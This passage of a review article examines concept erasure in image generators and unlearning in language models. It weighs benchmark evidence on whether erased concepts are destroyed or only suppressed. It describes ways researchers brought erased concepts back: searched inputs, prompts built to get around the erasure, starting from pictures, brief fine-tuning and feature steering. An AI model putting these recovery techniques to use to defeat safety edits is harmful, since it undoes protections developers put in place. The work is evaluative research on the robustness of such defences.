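Wang and colleagues argue that some damage to related concepts is unavoidable because the model represents them in overlapping ways. They recorded the activity in one cross-attention layer while the model drew different concepts, and treated the activity patterns for each concept as a region. Horses, ponies and donkeys had overlapping regions, while castles were well separated from most other things. The researchers then derived a lower limit on the damage:

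γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L.

Here ε is the highest probability, under any prompt, that the edited model draws the target. κ is the fraction of the target's region shared with other concepts. γ is the average change in the model's internal activity for prompts about those other concepts, and L is a limit on how much the probability of drawing a concept can change per unit change in that activity.

To reduce the target concept's probability from almost 1 to ε, an edit has to shift the activity for that concept by at least (1 − ε)/L. Part of the target's region also belongs to other concepts, so the shift affects them too. If there is any overlap, ε and γ can't both be zero.

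The proof makes the strong assumption that a successful edit shifts every point in the target's region by at least a minimum amount. It also requires prompts about other concepts to fall in the shared area often enough, which is questionable when most of those concepts have nothing to do with the target. And a change in the model's internal activity doesn't necessarily spoil the picture. The formula therefore explains why damage to neighbouring concepts is likely, but it can't predict how often the model will fail to produce a donkey.

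The experiments fit the explanation fairly well. Averaged over the five targets, no method both removed more than 90% of directly requested targets and kept more than 80% of the original success on their neighbours. STEREO removed 99.8% but kept only 18%, while UCE removed 81% and kept 89%. TRUST, which retrains only the parts of the model most closely associated with the target, came closest, removing 94% and keeping 76%. It would have passed if the threshold for neighbours had been 75%, so these averages show a difficult trade-off but don't prove that there is a fixed limit.

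Damage also increased with overlap. STEREO kept 32% of the original success on the castle's neighbours, where the estimated overlap was 0.27, but less than 2% on the dog's, where it was 0.89. Five more targets, tested with four methods, showed the same tendency more weakly, with the average for neighbours falling from 65 to 59% as overlap grew. On FLUX, a newer type of image generator, ESD kept 36 to 41% of neighbours and at least 95% of unrelated concepts. The researchers couldn't measure overlap reliably in that model, so the result confirms the pattern of damage but not its proposed cause.

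### Drawing a boundary around the target

More recent methods try to identify the target's neighbouring concepts in advance and protect them. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), which proposes its own method, points out that most benchmarks focus on how strongly the target is erased and show little about whether similar concepts survive. Results for methods that protect neighbours therefore need checking for both erasure and preservation.

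*SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the anchor, the concept that replaces the target. Many methods use an empty prompt or a general word like "sky". Changing only the anchor changed the results considerably. An anchor too similar to the target left some of the target's features in place, while an unrelated anchor did more damage to other concepts. The best anchors were siblings of the target, which belong to the same broader group but lack its defining features.

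SELECT uses a language model to suggest such siblings. It then discards those that have the same associated words as the target, since those words might reactivate the target. From the rest, it chooses the one that fits most naturally into ordinary prompts about the target. It adds other good candidates to a list of concepts that the erasure method must preserve.

Zhang and colleagues combined SELECT with an existing method, SPEED, and erased nine objects, including a dog, a banana and Spider-Man. The target still appeared in 36% of pictures with a general anchor, but in 0.5% with SELECT. Success in producing the target with synonyms and variants fell from 44% to 8%, which addresses the weakness that SEE exposed. The more complete erasure did no extra damage to neighbouring concepts, which scored 92.5% with SELECT and 91.6% with the general anchor.

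A language model also chose the neighbours for this test, so some of them may have been on the list that SELECT had protected. The benefit was uneven. Synonyms for "garbage truck" still worked in 22% of cases, and when the researchers combined SELECT with MACE to remove celebrities, the overall balance between removal and preservation was slightly worse than with a general anchor.

*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) presents NLCE, a method that looks for the target concept's neighbours in a large collection of Wikipedia titles. It selects titles close to the target in meaning, filters out abstract or obscure ones, and ranks the rest by visual similarity. It then weakens the directions in the model's text representation that correspond to the target, while restoring what these directions share with the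 neighbours. If traces of the target remain during generation, it finds the affected regions of the picture and clears the model's internal features there.

The researchers tested erasure on flowers and dog breeds, where related concepts are very similar. When NLCE erased the Bluetick breed, it disappeared completely and the model still drew 76% of the other breeds correctly. RECE, the best older method on this breed, also removed it completely and kept 73%. The difference was larger for the Chesapeake Bay Retriever, where NLCE kept 79% of other breeds and RECE kept 61%. But the erased breed still appeared in 16% of NLCE's pictures and in none of RECE's.

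The trade-off was clearer when ten breeds were erased at once. NLCE preserved 92% of the other breeds, compared with 20% for RECE, but the erased breeds still appeared in 27% of pictures, compared with 2% for RECE. That makes NLCE a poor choice for someone who needs the ten breeds gone, though it is much better than RECE for generating other dogs. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that NLCE may not remove nudity completely at balanced settings, and that stronger settings reduce picture quality.

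The third method, HGSS, addresses the category problem by looking up the words of each prompt in WordNet, a database that records, for example, that a poodle is a kind of mammal. Dai, Zou and colleagues (2026) introduce HGSS in *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery*. If the target is "mammal", HGSS treats "poodle" as part of it and subtracts that word's meaning from the numerical form of the prompt. A separate rule keeps it from mistaking a baseball bat for the animal and removing it. During the early steps of generation, HGSS also adjusts this numerical form to keep colours and other attributes attached to the right objects.

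With HGSS, erased categories appeared through their subtypes in 10% of pictures on SEE's category test, compared with 81 to 84% for the six older methods and about 30% for Semantic Surgery, which HGSS builds on. The rate was highest for indoor objects (25%) and kitchenware (19%), partly because many of their names are compounds, which are handled cautiously under the baseball-bat rule. Attribute leakage was 38%, close to the original model's 35%. When prompts contained two objects, the erased one still appeared in 41% of pictures, more often than with any of the six older methods.

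HGSS scored only 30% on the concepts it should have preserved. Dai and colleagues warn that this isn't directly comparable with the older methods' 53 to 67%, because the set of preserved concepts was different. On UnlearnCanvas, another benchmark, the model still drew about 95% of other objects correctly. The low figure may therefore come partly from the way they built the set, but it's still unclear how much HGSS would damage neighbouring concepts under SEE's original conditions. In their own comparison, adding only the dictionary step, which helps the method recognise more subtypes, reduced preservation from 31 to 21%. Adjusting attributes as well brought it back to 30%.

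Better recognition of related words can thus close much of the gap that SEE found, at least when a prompt contains a word that the system can connect to the target. But HGSS changes only how the model receives a prompt, not the model's weights, so anyone who can run the model without HGSS can still use it to generate poodles.

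## Is an erased concept gone from the model or only cut off from its name?

HGSS leaves the erased concept in the model, but a method that changes the weights may either destroy the concept or only steer the model away from it when a prompt names it. Lu and colleagues call the first *destruction-based removal* and the second *guidance-based avoidance*. Both give the same result when tested with prompts that name the concept, so the researchers gave edited models several other kinds of help in producing it and recorded when it came back.

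### Avoidance and destruction

Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, shows where the two accounts differ. The probability that a model produces picture x for prompt c is

p(x | c) = p(x) × p(c | x) / p(c).

Here p(x) is the probability of the picture when there is no prompt, and p(c | x) measures how well the prompt fits the picture. The last term is the same for every picture, so it doesn't affect which picture is most likely. Under avoidance, the edit lowers p(c | x) for the word "church" and pictures of churches, but p(x) stays about the same, so the model can still produce a church from an input the edit didn't cover. Under destruction, p(x) itself falls for those pictures, and changing the prompt doesn't do much to recover them. A diffusion model doesn't store these probabilities separately, so researchers have to infer from its behaviour which one changed.

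The pictures a model draws in place of the target are one clue. For an earlier workshop paper, *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues prompted each edited model with the erased name and generated 25 pictures per concept. Models edited by gradient ascent or the task vector method tended to settle on one replacement, which the researchers call a *memory sink*. In their explanation, the prompt still pulls the model toward the target, but pictures of the target have become so improbable that the model ends up at the nearest likely alternative. The replacements already existed in the original model. ESD, which fits the avoidance account, produced a more varied mix.

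This clue is only suggestive, because a method that deliberately redirects a painter's name to a generic painting would also give a consistent replacement, even if it left the painter's style intact in the model.

### What came back, and with what help

The full study covers seven erasure methods and 13 concepts, ten of them objects such as a church, a parachute and a garbage truck, and three of them painters' styles. Lu and colleagues generated more than 100,000 pictures with edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their tests supply four kinds of help:

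- **A searched-for input.** A program with access to the model's weights adjusts the numerical form of the prompt until the model reproduces example pictures of the target.
- **Part of a picture.** The edited model either fills in the hidden middle of a picture of the target or finishes a picture that the unedited model has started.
- **A disturbed generation process.** Extra random noise at each step lets the model reach pictures that it would normally miss.
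- **Steering by a classifier.** A small separate program, trained to recognise the target in unfinished pictures, pushes each step toward it.

The table gives the percentage of pictures in which an image classifier recognised the object. The named-prompt figures come from the preprint, and the others also appear in the final version.

| Method | Named prompt | Searched input | Hidden part filled in | Started picture finished | Extra noise | Classifier and noise | Unrelated concepts |
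|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 69.1 | 42.7 | 21.9 | 75.6 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 69.1 | 37.8 | 30.7 | 73.3 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 68.2 | 36.5 | 13.0 | 36.7 | 71.7 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 66.8 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 35.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 63.8 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 20.3 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 61.7 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 52.2 |

The clearest difference is between UCE and gradient ascent. Both look successful when the prompt names the erased concept, with rates of 4.4% for UCE and 0.6% for gradient ascent. With an input found by search, UCE's rate rises to 71.2%, while gradient ascent's stays at 0.6%. UCE therefore fits the avoidance account. Gradient ascent comes closer to destroying the concept, but it also does much more damage to unrelated concepts.

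The methods in between show why one test isn't enough. The task vector method looks nearly as thorough as gradient ascent when tested with a searched-for input, but the target returns in 35.1% of pictures when a classifier and extra noise steer the model. With RECE, a searched-for numerical input brings the target back in 58.2% of pictures, but a text prompt found by Lu and colleagues' second search program does so in only 7.2%. That program also raised gradient ascent's rate to 6.5%, so even the most destructive method in the study left something a search could reach. With some edited models, extra noise brought back churches where both search programs had failed.

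How easily an erased concept can be recovered also depends on which part of the network a method edits. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u changes the rest of the network. With an input found by search, the erased concept returned in 65.9% of pictures after ESD-x and 31.8% after ESD-u. The two methods preserved unrelated concepts about equally well.

Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods steer a model away from a concept without removing it. This is a reasonable reading of the table as a whole, but some tests support it more strongly than others.

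### How much of the picture came from the help?

A test that supplies part of the answer may measure that help rather than the model's knowledge. The clearest example is the test in which the model fills in a hidden part of a picture. All six methods in the table score between 61.7% and 69.1% on this test, including gradient ascent, which scores at most about 4% in every other column that measures the target's return. Most of the picture remained visible, so the classifier may have recognised a church from the walls around the gap.

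In the preprint, the researchers also used CLIP to score only the filled-in area. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, gradient ascent 24.8 and ESD-u 23.9. By this measure, ESD-u's fill resembled the target less than gradient ascent's did, although ESD-u is supposed to be the method that leaves the concept intact. The test therefore doesn't separate the two accounts well.

To interpret these percentages, a researcher needs two baselines. The unedited model shows the best result that the help can produce, which was 77.7% in the hidden-part test. A retrained control, which has never seen the target, would show how much the help achieves by itself. The share of the original ability that an edited model retains is then roughly

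retained share = (edited − control) / (unedited − control).

If the control hypothetically scored 20%, UCE's model would have retained (69.1 − 20) / (77.7 − 20), or 85%, and the model edited by gradient ascent would have retained 72%, so neither method would have removed much. If the control scored 60%, the shares retained would be 51% and 10%, and gradient ascent would have removed nearly everything. The published figures are compatible with either score, because Lu and colleagues didn't train such a control. For a model like Stable Diffusion, that would mean repeating the whole training run for each concept or group of concepts.

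The same objection applies to inputs found by search. The search technique, *textual inversion*, was first used to teach a generator about things in a user's own pictures without changing its weights. It can therefore supply visual information as well as find information already in the model. In their workshop paper, Lu and colleagues suggest that this search does best partly because it has access to the weights and to pictures of the target. A model never trained on pictures of garbage trucks might produce a passable one if a program could search for the right mixture of lorry, hopper and street. That would be recomposition with outside help, but the test would score it the same as residual knowledge.

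Comparing methods avoids part of this problem, because each edited model gets the same kind of help. When the unedited model starts a picture, UCE's model finishes it as the target in 42.7% of cases, while the model edited by gradient ascent does so in 1.1%. The unedited model's help can't explain this difference, and general damage can't explain all of it, since a model that still draws half of the unrelated concepts should produce the target more often than that. Gradient ascent therefore affected the target specifically, but it is harder to tell whether it destroyed the information or taught the model to spoil such pictures, because both would give a low score.

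Extra noise provides the cleanest evidence of residual knowledge, since random numbers contain no description of a church. If the target returns more often with added noise, the model must supply most of what the picture shows. However, Lu and colleagues let CLIP choose the best of two dozen attempts for each prompt. This fairly tests whether the model can still produce the target at all, but UCE's 21.9% is not the chance that a single attempt with added noise will produce it.

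### Where erasure held

People can give an image generator a text prompt, a numerical input learned from their own pictures, or an existing photograph to start from. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested three erasure methods with all three kinds of input. They removed ten everyday categories, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and used an object detector to count how often the target returned. For the learned inputs and the photographs, they distinguished between a user who has the edited model's weights and one who has only the original model and hopes that inputs that work on it will also work on the edited one.

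| Help given to the model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named prompt | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Prompt designed to get around the erasure | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Input learned on the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Input learned on the edited model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Start from a picture, using the original model | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Start from a picture, using the edited model | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

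Receler did well in two of these tests. Prompts designed to bypass the erasure produced the target in 14.8% of pictures, no more than ordinary prompts did, and inputs learned on the original model produced it in 12.4%. When Weng and colleagues slightly altered the example pictures before learning the inputs, ESD's rate rose from 41.2% to 74.0%, while Receler's barely changed, probably because Receler trains against such prompts during erasure. The drawback of this resistance is that Receler also badly damaged related concepts in EraseBench.

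Receler's protection weakened when the search could use the edited model itself, and the rate reached 56.0%. Receler does well in the first two rows of the table, which are the ones that matter for a company that keeps its weights private and accepts only text. A developer who publishes the weights has to consider all six rows.

The named-prompt rates are higher than in Lu and colleagues' study, where UCE left the target in 4.4% of pictures. The two studies used different objects and detectors, and some categories are much harder to erase than others. After UCE, birds remained in 3% of the pictures and automobiles in 44%. Weng and colleagues think automobiles are harder to remove because they vary so much in appearance.

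The last two rows contain the highest rates, but they are probably the weakest evidence about what the models retain. To edit a photograph, a program can run the generation process backward and calculate the starting noise that would lead to it. When the model then runs forward from that noise, it tends to reproduce the photograph, so the noise contains much of the picture. The figures in the table also come from runs with no text prompt to steer the model toward a different image. A model that had never been trained on airplanes might reproduce a photograph of one in the same way. Unless such a model is tested for comparison, a rate of 94% can't show whether the erased model retains the concept of an airplane or only reconstructs a picture from the noise.

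*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025) reports that a vast number of starting points can lead an edited model to the erased concept, and suggests that complete erasure may be intractable. This matters to anyone who lets users start from their own pictures. But perhaps no model could meet a standard of forgetting that rules out every such starting point. If suitable starting noise exists for almost any picture, even a model retrained without the concept would fail.

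One result in M-ErasureBench supports the avoidance account. When the starting noise came from a picture of the target, adding the target's name to the prompt made the target less likely to return. Even with the name, the target appeared in more than half of the pictures when the edited model had calculated the noise. The name seems to activate the suppression, and without it much of the edit has no effect.

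Weng and colleagues also propose a defence, IRECE, which finds the area of an unfinished picture that matches the target and replaces it with noise. In the hardest test, the last row of the table, IRECE lowered the rates to 35.1% for ESD, 54.4% for UCE and 42.2% for Receler. It can use the original, unerased model to locate the target, so like the Spiderman filter it may depend on a system that still recognises the concept the developer wanted to remove.

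### Bringing a concept back by further training

A stricter question is whether an erased concept stays away when someone trains the model a little more. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, put it to UCE and ESD. They point out that such methods promise only that

p(target | c) = 0 for every prompt c in C,

where C is the limited set of prompts that the developer had in mind. The formula sets no limit on what the model does with other prompts, or after a small change to its weights.

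Liu and Zhang tried two kinds of brief additional training. One used a common personalisation tool, which teaches a generator to draw a particular object from a few pictures of it. The other reversed the direction of ESD's training. Erased concepts often returned in convincing detail. Liu and Zhang conclude that the edits had suppressed the concepts without eliminating them.

By Liu and Zhang's definition, a concept isn't truly gone if a small change to the weights and the prompt can bring it back. But people use personalisation tools to add things a model has never seen, such as their own dog, so a control retrained without any knowledge of the concept could also fail this test. Liu and Zhang notice this tension, which they call a paradox between personalisation and erasure, but it also weakens their inference. A better test for residual knowledge would measure how much less training the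 edited model needs than the control to produce the concept.

The training material also affects what a concept's return can show. In the language-model experiments that Barez and colleagues cite, forgotten knowledge returned after training on harmless, unrelated text. That text couldn't have taught the model what it had forgotten, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. A concept's return after training on pictures of it is weaker evidence, because the pictures themselves teach the concept.

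Whether a model retained an erased concept or learned it again may not matter much to a developer who releases the weights. If a few pictures and a little computing restore the concept, the erasure offers little protection against a determined user in either case. The distinction matters when the developer decides what to fix, because a more thorough erasure method can remove a retained concept but can't stop the model from relearning it.

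### Searching inside the model

All the tests so far judge a model by its pictures. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, also look at its internal activity, using a tool called a *sparse autoencoder*. At every step of generation, each layer of a diffusion model produces long lists of numbers, or *activations*. A single number usually contributes to representing many different things, so the lists are hard to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each list h as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

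h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ.

The patterns d₁ to dₙ are called *features*, and the numbers z₁ to zₙ give their strengths. Training forces all but a few strengths to zero for any given list. Because so few features are active at once, researchers can often associate particular features with a concept.

Shi and colleagues trained their autoencoders only on the original model, then used them to read both the original and the edited model. They compared prompts that differed only in the target, such as the same scene with a cat and with a dog, to find which features responded to cats before erasure and how much that response weakened afterwards. They then added the original response back to a few dozen of the weakened features while the edited model generated new scenes. As a control, they added the same values to randomly chosen features.

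The study covers six erasure methods and 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough cases in which erasure had initially worked. The researchers ran two versions of the audit, which chose different layers. The target returned in 22 of the 67 combinations with one version, in 37 with the other, and in 40 with at least one of them.

Objects and nudity returned much more often than styles and copyrighted characters or logos, in 26 of 28 combinations compared with 14 of 39. After UCE, for example, cats came back in 76% of pictures and bicycles in 100%, while the random control produced neither. Pikachu didn't return after UCE, and Monet's style didn't return after any of the six methods.

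The researchers acknowledge that these figures are exploratory because they reused some test scenes while still making choices about the method. When they fixed everything in advance and repeated the test on cats and UCE with fresh pictures, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures, compared with none of 48 for the random control. The effect is real but much smaller than 76%, and it fell short of the margin they had originally required. Three people examined a sample from this combination and found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 pictures, compared with 1 of 20 for the control. On FLUX, the newer image generator, the audit did barely better than chance in a small trial with one dog breed, at 11 of 48 pictures against 8.

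The detectors could also give false positives. Some pictures counted as successes had cat fur but no cat, and in several bicycle combinations repeated frames crowded out the person specified in the prompt.

The target's return in this audit still doesn't prove that the edited model had retained it. The random control shows that an arbitrary disturbance isn't enough, and adding features for the wrong concept worked in only about 4% of pictures. But the right features come from the original model and carry information about the target. In another check, they could produce the target even when the prompt didn't mention it. Shi and colleagues therefore leave open whether the intervention strengthened a weakened memory, bypassed the edit or supplied the content. A retrained control would be harder to use here than in the other tests, because models from separate training runs generally arrange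 their activations differently, so a feature from one may mean nothing in the other.

The audit's results match Lu and colleagues' on one point. ESD-u, which leaves the cross-attention layers alone, was again harder to reverse than ESD-x for most concepts. Cats, for example, returned in 10% of pictures with ESD-u and 74% with ESD-x. Research on video generators points the same way. Xie, Zhang and Liu (2026) tested three erasure strategies on three video models and found that every strategy left some ability to produce the target, but those that intervened more deeply in the model were more robust. They also found that the target can be absent at the start of a video and gradually reappear, which tests on single frames can't detect.

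A failed attempt to bring a concept back is no more conclusive than a successful one. When Shi and colleagues also ran Lu's noise test with a single attempt per prompt, the target appeared in about 4% of pictures, while the better version of their own audit averaged 40% on the same combinations. For painters' styles, a simpler intervention did better than the audit. Adding the average difference in the original model's activations, without breaking it down into features first, brought back brushwork typical of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner in models where the sparse features had mostly failed. A style may involve too many small changes across the picture for a few dozen features to capture.

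## Can a language model work out a forgotten fact from the facts it keeps?

In experiments on image generators, it is hard to distinguish a stored concept from a reassembled one, partly because nobody can list exactly which parts make up a concept such as a cat. Written facts are easier to break into parts. Suppose a language model has forgotten who Camila Flores's child is but can still name her husband and identify him as the child's father. Someone who gets both facts from the model can deduce the forgotten one. The model might also make the deduction itself when asked about Camila's child. These possibilities need different tests, but researchers who study unlearning sometimes treat evidence for one as evidence for the other.

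### What it takes to forget one fact

Camila is an invented person from the 2024 research that introduced deep unlearning. That research defines a *fact* as a relation between two things, such as "husband" between Camila and a man, and a *rule* as a way to derive a new fact from known ones. The rule needed here is that if X's husband is Y and Z's father is Y, then X's child is Z. The rule treats this conclusion as certain, although in real life the child might come from Y's earlier marriage.

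If K is the set of facts that a model knows and R is the set of rules, someone can apply the rules to K, add the results and repeat until nothing new appears. The resulting set, Ω(K, R), is the *deductive closure* of K. An unlearning method that removes a set of facts U achieves deep unlearning of the target fact k if

k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R).

In words, k isn't among the remaining facts, and no chain of rules leads back to it.

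Deep unlearning is a stricter standard than retraining because it requires the developer to also remove some facts that are harmless in themselves. A developer could delete every sentence that says who Camila's child is and train a new model on the rest. That model would meet the definition of exact unlearning, but it would still learn who her husband is and who the child's father is, so the target would still follow from those facts.

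To keep the loss small, the developer needs a *minimal* set, which is a set of facts that achieves deep unlearning only if all of them are removed. There may be several such sets. For example, suppose a model knows ten facts about an invented family of Ana, her husband Ben and their daughter Cleo. Four are about how they are related: Ana's child is Cleo (the target), Cleo's mother is Ana, Ana's husband is Ben, and Cleo's father is Ben. The other six are their birthplaces and jobs. The rule about husbands and fathers lets the model deduce the target from the two facts about Ben. Suppose a second rule lets it deduce the target from "Cleo's mother is Ana". The model then has to lose the target, the fact about Cleo's mother and either one of the facts about Ben, so there are two minimal sets of three facts each.

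The 2024 research scores unlearning methods on two measures. If U* stands for a minimal set, they are

recall = the highest value of |U ∩ U*| / |U*| for any U*,

accuracy = |(K∖U*)∖U| / |K∖U*| for the U* with the highest recall.

Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, and accuracy is the share of all other facts that it kept. In the invented family, three attempts would score as follows.

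| Facts removed | Recall | Accuracy | Does the target still follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target only | 1/3 = 0.33 | 7/7 = 1.00 | Yes |
| The target, Cleo's mother and Ben's job | 2/3 = 0.67 | 6/7 = 0.86 | Yes |
| All four family facts and Ben's job | 3/3 = 1.00 | 5/7 = 0.71 | No |

If recall is below 1, the target can still be deduced in at least one way. If it could not be deduced, the removed facts would include a complete minimal set, and recall would be 1. The threshold of 0.8 in the researchers' experiment is therefore lenient.

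For that experiment, the researchers built EDU-RELAT, a data set with 100 fictitious people, 400 facts about family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. They trained four language models on these facts and then tried to remove 55 of the family facts, one at a time. They used gradient ascent, the task vector method, a version of the technique first used on the Harry Potter books, and *negative preference optimization* (NPO), which resembles gradient ascent but limits how far the model moves from the original.

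No method reached 0.8 on both measures with any model. Gradient ascent on Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, came closest. Its accuracy averaged 0.77 when recall was at least 0.8, and its recall averaged 0.75 when accuracy was at least 0.8. Even an accuracy of 0.8 is poor, since it means losing about a fifth of the other facts to forget one. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much damage. The supporting facts caused the difficulty, because deep unlearning of a single family fact could require removing more than ten others. Most of the unwanted losses were close to the target. With gradient ascent on the two Llama models, accuracy was above 0.8 for biographical facts but only about 0.6 for family relationships.

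All four models are old and small by current standards, with at most 8 billion weights. The two larger ones generally did better. A later version of the research added real facts and again found that the methods either left the target fact possible to deduce or removed too much other knowledge.

### Could someone else deduce it?

Few conclusions follow with certainty outside an invented family. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Meteorites form craters too, so the remaining facts don't prove that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but most people would guess correctly. To allow for such cases, the researchers replaced fixed rules with a judge.

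They tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 200 facts that each model knew, taken from a large database built mainly from Wikipedia. After unlearning, a program asked the edited model about related facts and kept those that it affirmed with enough confidence, in chains of up to three links. A second language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, received these facts together with the target and rated from 0 to 5 how confidently one could infer the target from them. Its instructions told it to use no outside knowledge. The score for a method is the average of

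(rating before − rating after) / rating before,

so a fall from 5 to 2 counts as 0.6.

For most combinations of model and method, the score was at least 20% lower than when the judge considered only the model's confidence in the target itself. Among methods that left at least 80% of the answers about nearby facts unchanged, the best scores were 0.585 for Llama and 0.534 for Qwen. Two methods scored above 0.9 but left only 18% and 61% of those answers unchanged.

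The judge can accept weak inferences. For example, one model had forgotten that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building complex in Toronto, but still affirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the forgotten fact from these two, but an architecture firm can be known for its work with a company without having designed every building the company owns. The judge was also given the conclusion to rate, whereas someone without it would have to think of it first.

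To check the judge against people, the researchers had three doctoral students rate 50 cases, and the students' average ratings correlated strongly with the judge's. When the ratings differed, the students had often missed routes to the forgotten fact among 50 to 100 related facts, and in other cases the judge had overlooked a step. A determined person working with a language model might therefore find more than either would alone.

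This matters more when the supporting facts are hard to find elsewhere. Anyone can look up who owns Brookfield Place, so making a model forget it adds little protection. If the supporting facts are private and the model is one of their few sources, leaving them in could defeat the purpose of removing the target.

### Cutting the routes to a fact

A developer could remove every fact that helps support the target, but this would remove a lot of harmless knowledge. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents DUMIC, a method designed to remove only enough to break every route to the target. DUMIC first prompts the model for related facts and searches its internal activity for names that don't appear in its answers. On one model, this search raised the share of targets with at least one usable route from 76% to 93%. Another language model then discards routes that don't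 support the target.

DUMIC chooses what to remove using a *minimum cut*, a standard technique for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal separates two points in a network. Suppose the target is the fact that a certain statue is in the town of Ashby, and the model has also learned the following facts.

| Supporting fact | Model's confidence |
|---|---|
| The statue is in the rose garden | 0.60 |
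| The rose garden is in Elm Park | 0.90 |
| The statue is next to the fountain | 0.50 |
| The fountain is in Elm Park | 0.80 |
| Elm Park is in Ashby | 0.95 |

One route from the statue to Ashby goes through the rose garden and the other through the fountain, and both need the fact "Elm Park is in Ashby". To break both routes, DUMIC removes the set of facts with the lowest total confidence from the model. The model's confidence in the Elm Park fact is 0.95. Removing the two facts about the statue would also break both routes, but their total is 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10, and every other combination that works has an even higher total. DUMIC would therefore remove the Elm Park fact, along with the target. If the model's confidence in the fact linking the statue to the fountain were only 0.30, the two statue facts would total 0.90, and DUMIC would remove those instead.

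Confidence is a crude measure of what the model loses when a fact is erased, because it ignores how many other answers depend on that fact. Without the fact about Elm Park, the model could no longer work out which town the rose garden or the fountain is in, while hardly any other answers depend on the facts about the statue.

After choosing the facts, DUMIC removes them with an ordinary unlearning method. Wang and colleagues tested it on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base, which are much larger than the models in the 2024 experiment. For each model, they chose the 100 Harry Potter facts with the most supporting routes. They scored a route as completely broken if the model answered wrongly about any fact on it or its confidence in any of those facts fell to zero. Otherwise, the score was the relative fall in confidence in the route's weakest fact. The table shows the results for NPO combined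 with training on facts the model should keep. The maximum for every score is 1.

| Model | Facts removed | Routes broken or weakened | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Targets only | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Qwen | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Qwen | Targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Gemma | Targets only | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
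| Gemma | Targets and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Gemma | Targets and minimum cut | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

On Qwen, the minimum cut gave most of the benefit of removing everything, with much less damage to nearby knowledge. It worked less well on Gemma, because many of the supporting routes remained. The results also depend on the unlearning method. With plain gradient ascent on Qwen, the minimum cut raised the score for routes from 0.80 to 0.93, but the share of nearby answers that stayed the same fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

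A model can get a high score for broken routes even if it has also lost nearby facts, because the measure counts any wrong answer about a supporting fact as successful removal. When Wang and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove all the supporting facts from Gemma, the model scored a perfect 1.00 for broken routes but zero on nearby facts and on the reasoning test. It still did almost as well as before on a test of general knowledge.

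DUMIC also became less effective as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average score across five unlearning methods was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. The researchers suggest that the search may have missed more routes for the additional targets, and a cut can't break undiscovered routes. Training only a small set of added weights, which takes less compute, also worked less well. In that setting, the method in the table scored slightly below zero, even with the minimum cut.

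### Asking the edited model itself

DUMIC's score measures whether the model still knows the supporting facts, but not whether the edited model can draw the conclusion from them. Two other benchmarks from 2026 come closer to testing this by asking the edited models indirect questions.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, use six types of indirect question. Some follow a chain of facts. For example, after a model has forgotten that a man named Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, the question is on which continent he held citizenship. Others apply a general rule, use another name for the same person, look for what several things have in common, eliminate alternatives, or reason backward from a consequence that turns out to be false. The benchmark calculates forgetting as

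1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before).

Six unlearning methods tested on three models gave results that varied widely with the type of question. On Llama 3.1 8B, the task vector method scored 59% on direct questions and 64% on chains, but only 28% on backward reasoning. Gradient ascent scored 89% on backward reasoning but only 33% on elimination, its weakest type. A method that shifts the model's attention away from important words actually raised accuracy on backward reasoning by 44%. A test with only one type of indirect question could therefore make a method look much better or worse than it is.

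Some forgotten answers came back when the researchers changed the prompts or the model, and for most methods this happened more often with indirect questions. No method achieved thorough forgetting, resistance to recovery and intact reasoning together. PALU, which concentrates on the first words of an answer, scored highest at forgetting real-world facts on Llama 3.1 8B, at 93% overall, but it halved the model's performance on a general reasoning test.

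Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, tested edited models on reversed questions and on questions that take two or three steps, though the models had trained only on direct questions. The scores measure how few words of the correct answer remain, so 1 means that none do. On Llama 3 8B, NPO scored 0.64 on direct questions, 0.41 on questions with several steps and only 0.21 on reversed ones. On Mistral 7B, gradient ascent scored 0.99 on direct questions but only 0.32 on reversed ones, which had scored 0.36 before unlearning.

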